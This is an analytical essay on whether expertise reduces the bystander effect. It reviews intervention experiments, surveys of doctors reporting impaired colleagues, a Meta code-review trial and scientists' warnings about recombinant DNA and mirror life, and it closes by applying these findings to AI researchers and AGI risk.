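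*Emergency Physicians as Good Samaritans* reports a 2015 survey that asked emergency doctors in Colorado whether they had ever given medical help while off duty. Of the 90 who replied, 78% had, with a median of two occasions per five years in practice. The settings included sports events, road accidents and the wilderness. But 77 of the 167 doctors invited did not reply, and if none of them had ever helped, the share among all those invited would be 42%. The survey also did not count the occasions when doctors could have helped but didn't come forward, so it cannot show how often they help when they have the chance. Most of the doctors who had helped (86%) said that at least one item from an emergency kit would have been useful the last time. Without equipment, an expert may be able to do little more than a layperson who has taken a short course.

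An aircraft cabin would be a better place to measure such a rate, because the crew ask everyone at once whether there is a doctor on board. The announcement also addresses doctors specifically, so they should be less likely to assume that the task is someone else's. So far the research has concentrated on attitudes and lacks a count of the doctors who heard the announcement but did not come forward. For instance, Hussien, Aljaghwani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Nature and Challenges Among Physicians in Saudi Arabia*, asked 368 doctors and medical interns about their confidence, preparedness and reasons for not volunteering. Almutairi, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Competence and Readiness of Physicians in Saudi Arabia*, a review of such work, describe the evidence on doctors' competence and preparedness as limited.

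*Prehospital emergency nurses' response* is the only study to compare professionals who did and did not respond to the same event, the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The nurses who responded that day had more knowledge, resilience and altruism than those who did not. Both groups were nurses, so the qualification alone cannot explain who responded. However, the researchers measured these traits afterwards, and nurses who treated casualties that day may have learned from it or come to see themselves as resilient.

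### People who stepped into crimes

Medical training might also matter in emergencies that are not mainly medical. In a 1981 study, Huston, Ruggiero, Conner and Geis compared 32 people who had intervened in dangerous crimes, such as armed robberies and muggings, with similar people who had not. The interveners had more training for emergencies and were also taller and heavier. *Crime Intervenor* (Geis, 1981), a pamphlet in favour of rewarding such people, describes a Californian comparison that seems to be the same study. It reports that interveners differed from ordinary citizens only in having some training in first aid, lifesaving, medicine or police work. It does not mention that they were also larger, which is an advantage when facing a mugger.

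First-aid training is little use for stopping a robbery, so if it made people more likely to step in, it probably did so by making them feel generally capable. Geis takes this view, describing the training as a basis for self-reliance. But people who would tackle a robber may also be more likely to sign up for a lifesaving course, so the training may not be what made them step in.

Another problem with the comparison is that most ordinary citizens have never watched an armed robbery, so some of those who had not intervened might have done so given the chance. A proper test would compare people who witnessed the same crime but differed in training.

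The people researchers can find are also unusual. For *Compensating Good Samaritans* (1976), Geis interviewed 25 of the 71 people who had received awards under a Californian law for citizens who come to others' aid. Someone who quietly talked two men out of a fight is unlikely to receive such an award. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, camera footage shows that bystanders who intervene in public aggression have a low risk of being victimised, so the award-winners' experiences were probably not typical. Shernock (1987), in *Bystander Response to Criminal Events*, reviewed the research on intervention in crime and thought no definitive conclusions were possible, though attitudes to crime and disorder seemed to play a part.

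### Randomised trials of training

Random assignment would remove most of these problems, but real emergencies are so rare that such a trial would be hard to run. France has about 61.5 cardiac arrests a year per 100,000 people. If each has one first bystander, a trial of 3,000 people would include about two first bystanders a year, on average.

A systematic review published in 2025 found little evidence on whether first-aid training leads people to help in real emergencies. According to Cochrane's summary, *Is first aid training for laypeople effective?*, the review included 36 studies with 15,657 participants. Training probably increases knowledge, skill and people's belief in their own ability in the month after a course. Only one study, with 3,070 participants, looked at whether people helped in real emergencies, and they had too few opportunities to do so for the reviewers to draw a conclusion.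 No study measured the quality of first aid in real emergencies, and the effect of training on people's stated willingness to help is also very uncertain.

Because emergencies are scarce, Van de Velde and colleagues staged one in their Belgian trial of a lesson on the barriers to helping. After 144 people had received 24 hours of ordinary first-aid training, the researchers randomly assigned half to that lesson and half to a control lesson. Each lesson lasted two hours, and the control lesson covered alcohol and drug incidents, according to the trial's registration, *Bystander Helping Behaviour for Myocardial Infarction Following First Aid Training*. People taught about the barriers took an average of 55.5 seconds to seek help, compared with 56.5 seconds for the control group.

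This is weaker evidence against such lessons than the nearly identical averages suggest. The researchers could analyse only 58 of the 144 participants, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the lesson could have made people about a third faster or 40% slower. Half of the control group remained in the analysis, compared with only 31% of the group that took the extra lesson, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.02). The remaining members of the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would normally have balanced.

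The lesson also had little room to increase the number of people who helped. Of the participants in the analysis, 57% asked a bystander to get help, 40% left the victim to get it themselves, and only 3% did not seek help. This is encouraging, but every participant had just finished a first-aid course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have sought help without it.

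## What happens when the other bystanders are skilled too

Nurses on a ward usually face emergencies alongside other nurses. A skilled bystander tends to bear more of the responsibility for helping because few others could do the job, but a skilled companion gives everyone else a good reason to leave the job to the companion. Bickman (1969), in *The Effect of the Presence of Others on Bystander Intervention*, used the example of a drowning. A man who knows that nobody else on the shore can swim should feel as responsible as if he were alone, but he can reasonably wait for a lifeguard to dive in if one is beside him.

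A skilled person's inaction is also stronger evidence that nothing is wrong. The bystander in the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is hurt. If he believes that a doctor would ignore 2% of real injuries and 95% of harmless falls, a doctor's inaction should lower his estimate to 2%, rather than the 10% in that example. A calm expression is weaker evidence, because doctors learn to stay composed. If a doctor would look calm in 60% of real emergencies, a calm face should lower the estimate only to 39%. In the first few seconds, though, the bystander may have only the doctor's face to judge by.

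### Companions who could not reach the victim

Bickman tested whether the presence of another bystander reduces helping when that bystander is unable to help. The participants were 135 women at Brooklyn College who thought they were taking part in a telepathy experiment over an intercom. Each sat alone in a cubicle and heard another woman, actually a recording, cry out that a bookcase was falling on her, then a scream and a crash. In most conditions a third woman, also recorded, seemed to be listening. Half of these participants believed she was in a nearby cubicle, and half believed she was in another building.

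Within six minutes, 77% of the women had reported the accident when the other bystander was nearby, compared with 90% when she was in another building. With 60 women in each group, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The difference in speed is clearer. After one minute, 50% had gone for help when the other bystander was nearby and 72% when she was not. Of the 14 women who never helped when the other bystander was nearby, six said they had expected her to tell the experimenter. None of the six non-helpers in the other group gave that reason.

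Bickman also tested women who believed that nobody else had heard the crash. They responded about as fast as women with a silent companion in another building, and faster than those with a silent companion nearby. This suggests that a companion's influence depends on whether she could act, and that her mere presence does little. But each of these groups had only 15 women, too few to show that a distant companion has no effect.

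Korte (1970), in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, used a similar design with 60 men at Harvard's summer school. The men heard the experimenter have an apparent asthma attack over an intercom. Half believed the other two participants were strapped to recording equipment, and the other half believed they were free to move. The experimenter was found by 50% of the men who thought the others were strapped down and 37% of those who thought the others could move.

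Korte reports this difference as marginally significant (p < 0.07), but that analysis used the percentages from the six experimental conditions as its data. A test on the 60 individual men gives a p-value of about 0.4. The difference is in the same direction as Bickman's but adds little evidence for that result.

In both experiments, "able to help" meant being close enough or free to move, and reporting a crash or opening a door required no skill. The results support the general idea that people leave emergencies to those who can deal with them, but they do not show that people defer to expertise in particular.

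### What the other person says

Both researchers also varied what the other bystanders said, and alarmed remarks had opposite effects in the two studies. In Bickman's, 77% of participants went for help within 42 seconds if the other woman insisted that the victim was hurt, 43% if she said nothing, and 27% if she assumed that something had merely hit the intercom. In Korte's, 55% helped if the others were silent, 40% if they made light of the attack, and 35% if they sounded alarmed.

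Part of Bickman's result comes from the timing method. The clock started only when the other woman had finished speaking, so participants who heard her had extra time to decide. Bickman also left out six women who responded before hearing most of what she said. This exaggerates the advantage of an alarmed companion over a silent one, but it does not explain the large gap between alarm and reassurance.

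Korte suggests that the men who heard alarm expected the others to act on it, and their questionnaire answers support this. An alarmed companion shows a bystander that the emergency is real, but also that somebody else may deal with it. If the companion is too far away to help, the bystander learns only that the emergency is real. In Bickman's experiment, 14 of 15 women acted within 42 seconds when the alarmed bystander was in another building, compared with 9 of 15 when she was nearby (p = 0.08). Emergency call handlers are in the same position as the woman in the other building, since they can tell a caller that a collapse is serious but cannot take over.

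### A companion with medical training

Darley and Latané included a small test of expertise in their intercom experiment. Some participants heard the other listener introduce himself as a premedical student who occasionally worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital in New York. All of these participants responded before the end of the seizure, compared with 62% of those with an ordinary companion, male or female. They took 60 seconds on average, compared with 94 seconds for participants with an ordinary male companion and 92 seconds for those with a female one. According to Bickman, Darley had expected the premedical student to reduce helping the most.

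But only five women were in the condition. All five responded, which is compatible with a true response rate anywhere between about 48% and 100%, so the medical student could have made people somewhat less likely to respond, or much more likely. Writers who cite this result as evidence that a companion's competence makes no difference are relying on too few people.

Bickman reports another explanation, from Darley. Participants only had to tell someone about the seizure, and a medical student is no better at that than anyone else. Every participant who left her room met an assistant in the corridor and went to him or her, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have left the treatment to the expert.

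In *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, Schwartz and Clausen (1970) repeated the seizure experiment with 179 students and distinguished reporting the emergency from helping the victim directly. Women responded more slowly when other bystanders were present, and more slowly still when one of them was medically competent. Ordinary bystanders made women less likely to report the seizure but did not affect direct help. When a medically competent bystander was present, women gave less direct help but reported the seizure more often.

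The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A medically competent companion made women in the larger experiment more likely to report the seizure, and reporting was the only response that Darley and Latané could observe. The women also seem to have divided the work sensibly, since somebody with no training may do more good by fetching help than by crowding round a man a medical student is about to treat. But if the medical student stays in his room, the victim loses a helper and gets only a slower report.

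Schwartz and Clausen found that the presence of others did not slow men down. In Darley and Latané's study, men responded about as quickly as women, but all 13 men believed one other person was listening, so there were no lone men for comparison. Schwartz and Clausen had predicted a sex difference from the norms that apply in emergencies. Students in 1970 may have thought a man should deal with a crisis whoever else was there, and the difference might not appear today.

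Company and a competent bystander had particularly strong effects on women who tended to accept reasons for denying responsibility. A medically trained companion therefore seems to be partly a sound reason for holding back and partly a convenient excuse. Some of Bickman's participants also seem to have looked for excuses. The experimenter told 60 women that their fellow bystander was in another building, but 11 of them said afterwards that she could have helped, and these 11 tended to respond slowly. Some were probably just confused, but Bickman suspected that others had imagined she was closer to avoid being the only person responsible.

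In Schwartz and Clausen's experiment, participants who had information about what to do helped faster and more directly, while having a competent companion had the opposite effect. Both influences are present in a team of experts, so how readily its members help depends on which is stronger.

### Being able to help and being expected to

Professionals are usually both able to help and expected to, but experimenters can separate the two. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) made some participants leaders and others subordinates in a group task. Another member of the group then seemed to choke. Leaders were quite likely to help, while subordinates generally did not. To help, leaders had to break the experimenter's instructions and so give up their leading role.

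The discussion leaders had no more skill at treating choking than their subordinates, and their authority did not formally cover medical emergencies. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that leadership acts as a general cue to responsibility, which makes leaders less prone to diffusion of responsibility. In the experiment on Red Cross training, by contrast, students had the skill but no special role, and they helped no more often than others.

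A later experiment suggests that being named leader does not always make a person more likely to volunteer. In *The effect of leadership in volunteer dilemmas*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Drost (2015) told 206 people they were in groups of four playing for money. Each could choose €2 or €4, but nobody would be paid unless at least one member (in some groups, two) chose €2. Leaders chose €2 51% of the time, followers 61%, and people with no role 65%. The differences were not significant, and leaders felt no more responsible than followers.

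Giving up €2 is very different from rescuing somebody who cannot breathe, and the leaders had only a title assigned by a computer, with nothing to lead. Each group also had two leaders, so neither could conclude from the title that the job was his or hers. The same may be true of a nursing qualification on a ward full of nurses. Drost cites a similar experiment by Okere (2012) in which leaders did volunteer more often than subordinates, so the result may depend on such details.

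In Drost's experiment, 50% of participants volunteered when the group needed one volunteer, and 68% did when it needed two. If the same holds in emergencies, experts should be more likely to help with tasks that need several people, such as a long resuscitation, than with tasks that one person can do, such as raising the alarm.

People also respond to what they think a companion will do, regardless of what the companion is able to do. When the nearby bystander in Bickman's experiment made light of the crash, six women concluded that she was not going to help, and they responded after an average of 25 seconds. Two others thought the victim needed help but expected the bystander to provide it, and they took 125 and 140 seconds. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that an able companion does not relieve others of responsibility when she is clearly not going to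 act.

### When everyone present is an expert

Neither these experiments nor the earlier one with nurses put a skilled participant among companions known to have the same skill. A direct test would stage the same accident for nurses who were alone, with laypeople, or with other nurses.

Other findings give some reason to expect that skilled bystanders will discourage each other from helping. The Arsenal supporters in the virtual bar may have left the victim to fellow fans who had the same duty to help, and professionals may leave a victim to colleagues for the same reason. Professionals are also similar to one another, so one person's calm may persuade the others, as the similar companion's calm did in Smith, Smythe and Lien's experiment.

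Expertise may protect a bystander less when a whole team looks calm than when one person does. In the earlier example, one calm companion lowered a trained bystander's estimate from 95% to 68%. If four equally credible colleagues all look calm, and the bystander treats each as an independent judge, the estimate falls to 0.3%. The arithmetic is right, but pluralistic ignorance means the colleagues are not independent, so experts who know this should trust the group's calm much less than the calculation implies.

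A survey of hospital nurses provides indirect evidence. For a master's thesis at the University of Ioannina in Greece, *Το φαινόμενο του παρευρισκόμενου στην κλινική πράξη* ("The bystander phenomenon in clinical practice"), Ντασκαγιάννη (2025) surveyed about 100 nurses at the university hospital on how they would respond to imagined emergencies. In one, an elderly patient loses consciousness in a crowded emergency department, and none of the doctors and nurses nearby has reacted. In another, an intensive care patient's airway suddenly becomes blocked, and the other staff hesitate.

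| Nurses answering "quite" or "very" (of 101) | Collapse in the emergency department | Blocked airway in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to intervene at once | 73% | 59% |
| Influenced by the presence of other nurses | 40% | 42% |
| Confident of being able to intervene in emergencies | 68% | 49% |

Most nurses expected to act even though their colleagues had not. They were less willing to intervene in intensive care, where they also felt less confident, but they reported nearly the same influence from other nurses. This suggests that doubts about skill caused more of the drop in willingness than the presence of colleagues did. Only 11 of the 101 nurses worked in intensive care, so many were imagining a procedure they would rarely perform.

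Ντασκαγιάννη concludes that the bystander effect influences nurses' decisions and that training and experience reduce it. The survey found that nurses with more training and experience were more willing to intervene, but this is a main effect. Colleagues were present in both emergencies, so the answers cannot show how much more willing the nurses would have been alone, or whether the presence of colleagues reduced willingness less among experienced nurses.

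The question about other nurses also did not measure the direction of their influence on the decision. A nurse might answer "very" because she would wait for a colleague, or because she would start at once, knowing that a colleague could take over. People are poor judges of this influence, as Darley and Latané's students were, so the true share of nurses who are strongly influenced could be well above or below the 40% who reported it.

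Hospital teams also have a hierarchy. Ντασκαγιάννη suggests that nurses often assume that responsibility lies with more specialised staff, such as doctors, and so delay acting. A clear hierarchy could speed up the response if the most senior person is present and knows that everyone is waiting. It is most likely to cause harm when that person has not noticed the problem, because junior staff may take the inaction as a judgement that no action is needed.

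### An illustration with one nurse and with five

Imagine that one victim has a nurse and four laypeople nearby, and another has five nurses. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a nurse who knows she is the only nurse present acts 80% of the time, so the first victim has an 80% chance of skilled help. The second victim's chance depends on how much each nurse holds back because of the others. If the nurses decide independently, the earlier formula for the victim's chance of help gives the results below.

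| How five nurses share responsibility | Each nurse's chance of acting | Victim's chance of a nurse's help |
|---|---|---|
| They do not share it | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Each chance is divided by the square root of five | 36% | 89% |
| Each chance is divided by five | 16% | 58% |

The second victim, with five nurses present, is better off as long as each nurse's chance of acting stays above about 28%. Each of the five can therefore be much less likely to act than a single nurse among laypeople would be. But if the five split the responsibility equally, the victim would be safer with the single nurse.

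Whether the nurses decide independently matters as much as how they share responsibility. If they watch each other so closely that either all of them act or none does, the victim's chance of being helped is no better than the chance that a single nurse acts. Under the square-root rule, it falls from 89% to 36%, less than half the first victim's chance.

The comparison also assumes that the nurses know who else is a nurse, which they may not when off duty and out of uniform. A lone nurse who wrongly suspects that the other four bystanders are nurses too might act only 36% of the time, leaving the first victim much worse off. If five nurses each believe they are the only one, each would act 80% of the time, and the second victim would almost certainly get help.

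Laypeople can make up for some of a nurse's hesitation by giving whatever help they can. If each of the four laypeople acts 20% of the time, the first victim has a 92% chance of getting some kind of help, slightly more than the 89% from five nurses under the square-root rule. If all four leave it to the nurse, the chance is 80%.

Putting one nurse in charge would improve the worst of the three cases in the table. If she acts 80% of the time, as a lone nurse would, and the other four still act 16% of the time, the victim's chance of getting help from a nurse rises from 58% to 90% with no change in anyone's skill.

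## Whether professionals act on dangers in their own field

A patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes, but an incompetent surgeon can harm patients for years. Colleagues who notice a slow danger like this have time to check their suspicions and ask what others think, which should reduce pluralistic ignorance. But they also have time to put off acting, and the longer a problem lasts, the easier it is to assume that somebody has already reported it.

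Group membership is also less likely to favour the victim. A doctor who suspects a colleague of incompetence shares a profession, and perhaps a friendship, with that colleague, while the patients at risk are outsiders. Professional norms can conflict, because written codes require doctors to speak up but loyalty to colleagues discourages it.

### Doctors who know of a dangerous colleague

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of American doctors in seven specialties, which 1,891 (64%) answered. In the previous three years, 309 (17%) had personally known of a doctor in their own hospital, group or practice who was incompetent or was impaired, for instance by alcohol or illness. Of those 309, 67% had reported the most recent case to a hospital, professional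 society or other authority.

The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires doctors to report such colleagues, but only 64% of the respondents completely agreed that doctors should report every case. Some of those who stayed silent may therefore have disagreed with the rule, at least partly, rather than accepted it and failed to follow it.

Doctors could give more than one reason for not reporting. The most common, which 58 doctors gave, was a belief that someone else was taking care of the problem. Forty-six thought nothing would happen if they reported, 36 feared retribution, 30 thought it was not their responsibility, and 27 thought the colleague would be punished too harshly.

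DesRoches and colleagues found that 19% (58) of the 309 doctors who knew of a colleague with a problem thought someone else was dealing with it. The figure is easy to misread because the 309 include doctors who did report a colleague. About 105 had not reported their most recent case. If all 58 were among them, they would make up 55% of that group. The true share is probably lower, because the question covered any occasion in three years, and a doctor might have reported one colleague but not another.

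Those 58 doctors may also have been right that somebody else had acted. A doctor who knows that the head of department has opened an inquiry into a colleague has little reason to report that colleague again. Diffusion of responsibility better describes a doctor who only assumes that somebody has acted.

For *Am I my brother's keeper?*, Weenink, Westert and colleagues surveyed 1,277 people in ten Dutch health professions, including nurses, dentists and pharmacists. Of those who had encountered an impaired or incompetent colleague and done nothing, 25% said that others had already taken action and 17% said that it was other people's responsibility. The most common reason, which 39% gave, was that they could not prove the problem, a difficulty that people who witness a seizure rarely have.

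Two other surveys found similar rates of action. Medical Xpress' *1 in 3 doctors afraid to report underperforming colleagues* (2011) describes a 2009 survey of British doctors. In *Physicians' norms and attitudes towards substance use in colleague physicians*, Geuijen, de Rond and colleagues (2020) asked Dutch doctors whether they had ever suspected a colleague of using alcohol or controlled medicines at work.

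| Survey | People surveyed | Knew of or suspected a problem | Of those, took action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DesRoches and colleagues | 1,891 American doctors | 17% in three years | 67% (reported to an authority) |
| Medical Xpress | Over 1,000 British doctors | Almost 20% in three years | Nearly 75% (raised the alarm) |
| Weenink and colleagues | 1,277 Dutch health professionals | 31% in one year | 69% (any action) |
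| Geuijen and colleagues | 1,685 Dutch doctors | 29% at any time | 65% (any action) |

The percentages in the last column are similar, but they cover different kinds of action. Of the 259 Dutch professionals who acted in Weenink and colleagues' survey, only 46 took formal action, such as going to the organisation's board or the health inspectorate. They were about 12% of everyone who had met such a colleague. Most of the others talked to the colleague concerned or to other colleagues, which may often be the better first step.

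All four surveys rely on people's own accounts, and DesRoches and colleagues expect that doctors under-reported how often they stayed silent because it reflects badly on them. Response rates were also low in the Netherlands (28.5% in Weenink and colleagues' survey). The real rates of action could easily be lower than those in the table.

Geuijen and colleagues also asked doctors what they would do if they suspected a colleague, and 97% said they would act. The gap between that figure and the 65% who acted on a real suspicion is a good reason to discount professionals' predictions of their own courage. Lack of courage doesn't explain the whole gap, since a real suspicion is often vaguer than an imagined one.

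### Newer figures on doctors' silence

More recent British surveys mostly concern hesitation and fear. In the General Medical Council's *GMC survey reveals over a fifth of trainee doctors feel hesitant* (2025), 21% of trainees said they had hesitated at least once in the past year to escalate a patient's care, which usually means calling in someone more senior, though they may still have gone on to do so. The figure was nearly a third in surgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine.

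The British Sociological Association describes a survey of more than 1,100 resident doctors in 25 English hospitals. In the previous year, 20% had kept silent about unsafe practices because they feared conflict, and 22% because they felt raising concerns would be pointless.

Doctors may also be becoming less confident about speaking up. According to The Independent, the British Medical Association found that 26% of 1,578 doctors in 2024 would not feel confident raising concerns about patient care, compared with 10% of about 7,900 in 2018. However, the 2024 survey had far fewer respondents, and unhappy doctors may have been more likely to answer it.

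These newer figures show that silence remains common in medicine. But a doctor who is the only person to know about a problem can also stay silent, out of fear or a belief that speaking up is futile, so the figures are not evidence of a bystander effect.

### Numbers, loyalty and outsiders

DesRoches and colleagues found that doctors in the smallest practices reported least often. After adjustment for specialty, experience and other factors, 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors had reported the colleague, compared with 76% of doctors in hospitals and 77% of those in universities. If the number of colleagues were the main influence, doctors in the smallest practices should report most often, because they have the fewest people to leave the job to.

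This does not disprove the bystander effect, since large and small practices differ in much more than the number of witnesses. A hospital usually has a procedure for complaints and someone whose job is to receive them. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report, or may depend on other doctors for referrals and fear losing them. In a two-person practice, the incompetent colleague may be the doctor's only partner. Whichever of these differences mattered, they outweighed any effect of the number of witnesses.

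In the Dutch survey, 79% of professionals acted when the colleague worked in their own organisation and 50% when the colleague worked elsewhere, so loyalty to close colleagues does not seem to dominate either. They were also more likely to know what to do about a colleague of their own profession at their own workplace (72%) than at another (30%). It is easier to speak privately to a colleague or supervisor in the same workplace, and that may matter more than any wish to protect the group.

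People on the edge of a group may find it harder to accuse a member. In the American survey, 45% of doctors trained abroad reported the colleague, compared with 73% of those trained in the United States. Doctors from under-represented ethnic minorities reported in 47% of cases and other doctors in 68%, but this comparison is imprecise because only 27 minority doctors had known of such a colleague. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many fully accepted the duty to report. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that outsiders may feel more vulnerable to retribution.

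### Open secrets at work

The doctors' surveys did not vary how many colleagues knew about the problem. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) used a workplace survey and two experiments to test their prediction that employees would be less willing to tell a manager about a problem when they thought their co-workers knew about it too.

Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a university summary of the research, describes a survey of 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers. The employees were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as common knowledge. The survey alone doesn't rule out other explanations. People may have learned to live with a problem that everybody knows about, or somebody may have already raised it without success.

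The two experiments, which avoid much of that difficulty, gave the same result. One placed 163 undergraduates in a hierarchy in a laboratory. The other asked 440 American workers what they would do in a hypothetical situation. In all three studies, the result held after the researchers adjusted for whether people felt safe to speak up and whether they thought it would make a difference. Fear and the belief that speaking up is futile, the reasons English doctors gave, therefore do not seem to explain it.

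Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect should be strongest when co-workers have good relationships with managers, and they report evidence for this. An employee can leave it to a colleague to speak up only if managers would listen to that colleague. Similarly, Bickman's students held back mainly when another listener was close enough to help. Friendly managers may therefore hear less than they expect about problems that everyone knows about, because each employee thinks somebody else will mention them.

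However, a manager needs only one employee to speak up. Suppose an employee who alone knows about a problem has a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten employees know and decide independently, each needs only a 7% chance of reporting it for the manager to have the same 50% chance of finding out. An open secret that lasts for months therefore suggests either that each employee has become extremely reluctant to speak or, more plausibly, that they are not deciding independently. They may all fear the same boss, or infer from each other's silence that staying quiet is sensible.

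### Asking one engineer instead of a team

An organisation can try to prevent this by making one person responsible. Meta, which owns Facebook, tested the idea on its software engineers. At least one engineer has to approve a colleague's code change before Meta adds it to its products. The engineer who wrote the change can ask either a particular person or a whole team to review it. If they ask a team, each member may leave the review to the others.

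*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 12,500 code authors. When an author in the experimental half asked only a team for a review, software also assigned it to one engineer, picked at random from the three it ranked as the likeliest reviewers. In the other half, the request went only to the team. Naming a reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance with so many authors. This measure included waiting time but not the time authors spent revising their code. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change in both halves, so they do not seem to have rushed.

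The named engineer was also likely to be a good match, which might have sped up the review regardless of responsibility. The software gave most weight to how long engineers had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been asked to do. In an earlier experiment by the same team on 82,000 code changes, better software raised the share of changes reviewed by one of its top three suggestions from 59% to 73%, but had no significant effect on time in review. Better matching alone did not seem to speed up reviews, but this was a weak test because authors clicked on a suggestion for only about a fifth of the changes.

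A more serious problem is that engineers probably received both requests that named them and requests sent only to their team. If they handled the named requests first, team requests in the other half of the experiment may have waited longer than usual, which would exaggerate the benefit of naming a reviewer. One developer complained that named requests would take time away from other reviews. Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, but they do not report a similar check for requests that went only to a team.

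Rigby and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that assigning responsibility changes what experts do in their ordinary work. It does not fully support their conclusion that naming a reviewer effectively minimised the bystander effect, because they did not measure the delay that remained. Meta's reviewers each had a particular piece of code to check, whereas the leaders in Drost's money game had a title but no task of their own, and they volunteered no more than anyone else.

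Reviewing code is also much easier than reporting a colleague. It is part of an engineer's job and accuses nobody, and someone would eventually have reviewed most of the changes anyway. The benefit might be larger in a hospital that named one doctor to look into concerns about colleagues, because nobody would otherwise act on some of those concerns. It might also be smaller, if the named doctor were afraid to act.

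### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have sometimes acted together on dangers created by their own work. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, calling the result recombinant DNA. Some who heard about proposed experiments with viruses and bacteria warned their colleagues about the hazards. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, then asked for help from Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who worked in the field.

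According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg brought together seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, the group asked researchers to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Time's *Doomsday* describes the request as covering experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

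Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause. Such compliance is remarkable, though the technique was so new that probably few laboratories could have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries (134 according to Time) met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists. They drew up guidelines for containing the hazards, and research resumed.

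The pause delayed the experiments it covered by about seven months. This was a real sacrifice for researchers racing to be first, but it was temporary and their competitors were making it too. People still pursued the technology's commercial value. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, before the Asilomar meeting.

Eugene Russo, writing in *The Scientist* 25 years later, called the response remarkably swift. Research on bystanders suggests some reasons. Handler's request assigned the problem to a particular person, much as Meta's software assigned code to a particular engineer. The letter then told every biologist in the field that some of its leading members were worried, so nobody had to judge the danger by how calm their colleagues seemed. It also accused no one of wrongdoing. These explanations fit what happened, but a single case cannot show which of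 them mattered.

### The warning about mirror life

In a more recent case, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned about mirror bacteria long before anyone could create them, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* that December. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth generally uses only one. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. They feared that immune systems would fail to stop these bacteria, which could then cause untreatable infections and damage whole ecosystems.

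The warning about mirror bacteria had 38 authors, who also produced a 299-page technical report. The New York Times (2024) reported that they wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, say the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. These two writers expect that scientists could build mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years.

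Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of those who gave something up. According to Common Dreams, she had been trying to create a mirror cell but changed direction in 2023, after studying the risks. She did so before the group went public, when she could not have known how many others would join her.

Most of the other authors probably risked much less. Stanford University (2024) lists immunology, ecology, planetary science and policymaking among the group's fields, and few people in those fields would have built a mirror cell anyway. They had the expertise to judge the danger, and their careers did not depend on ignoring it. This may have made the warning easier to organise, and it means that fewer scientists made a sacrifice than wrote the warning.

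Acting early also required less sacrifice, because no laboratory had to close and no company had to withdraw a product. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist and one of the authors, argued that thinking about mirror life now could prevent it completely. The authors planned a series of discussions for 2025. Acting on the danger will be harder if mirror bacteria are nearly within reach and a laboratory has spent years trying to make them.

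### The dangers nobody warned about

Both cases are well known because scientists acted. When specialists notice a danger and keep quiet, they leave no open letter or conference for historians to study, so the famous cases are weak evidence of how often professionals respond. In a hypothetical example, acting together on ten serious dangers in their own fields would be an excellent record for scientists who had noticed only 12, but a very poor one for scientists who had noticed 200.

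The surveys of doctors are a better guide to how often professionals act, because they also count people who did nothing. But reporting a colleague differs from pausing research. One determined doctor can alert a hospital to an incompetent surgeon even if ten others say nothing, while one laboratory can make a pause fail. If 20 laboratories could do a dangerous experiment and each independently had a 95% chance of respecting a pause, the chance that all 20 would respect it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

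In 1939, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results anyway. Time compares this episode with the recombinant DNA pause.

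## How far AI researchers resemble the bystanders who help

Thousands of AI researchers may know about the same danger, and each knows that others could act on it. Acting could mean questioning a project, turning to safety research, refusing a task or warning the public. If the bystander effect applies, each researcher is less likely to act because colleagues could act instead. No experiment seems to have tested this on AI researchers, so any prediction must rest on how closely their situation matches those in which bystanders helped.

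Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) used the smoke-filled room in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* to explain why experts might do nothing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by assuring people that they can leave without looking foolish. He thought no event would do the same for AGI, because people could always dispute what an advance meant, so researchers who feared embarrassment would keep waiting. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) doubted that even real fire alarms work this way, and described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace tentatively accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but expected concern to grow anyway, if too slowly, as evidence builds up and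 a few people risk speaking first. The smoke experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it lasted only minutes, while researchers have had years to respond.

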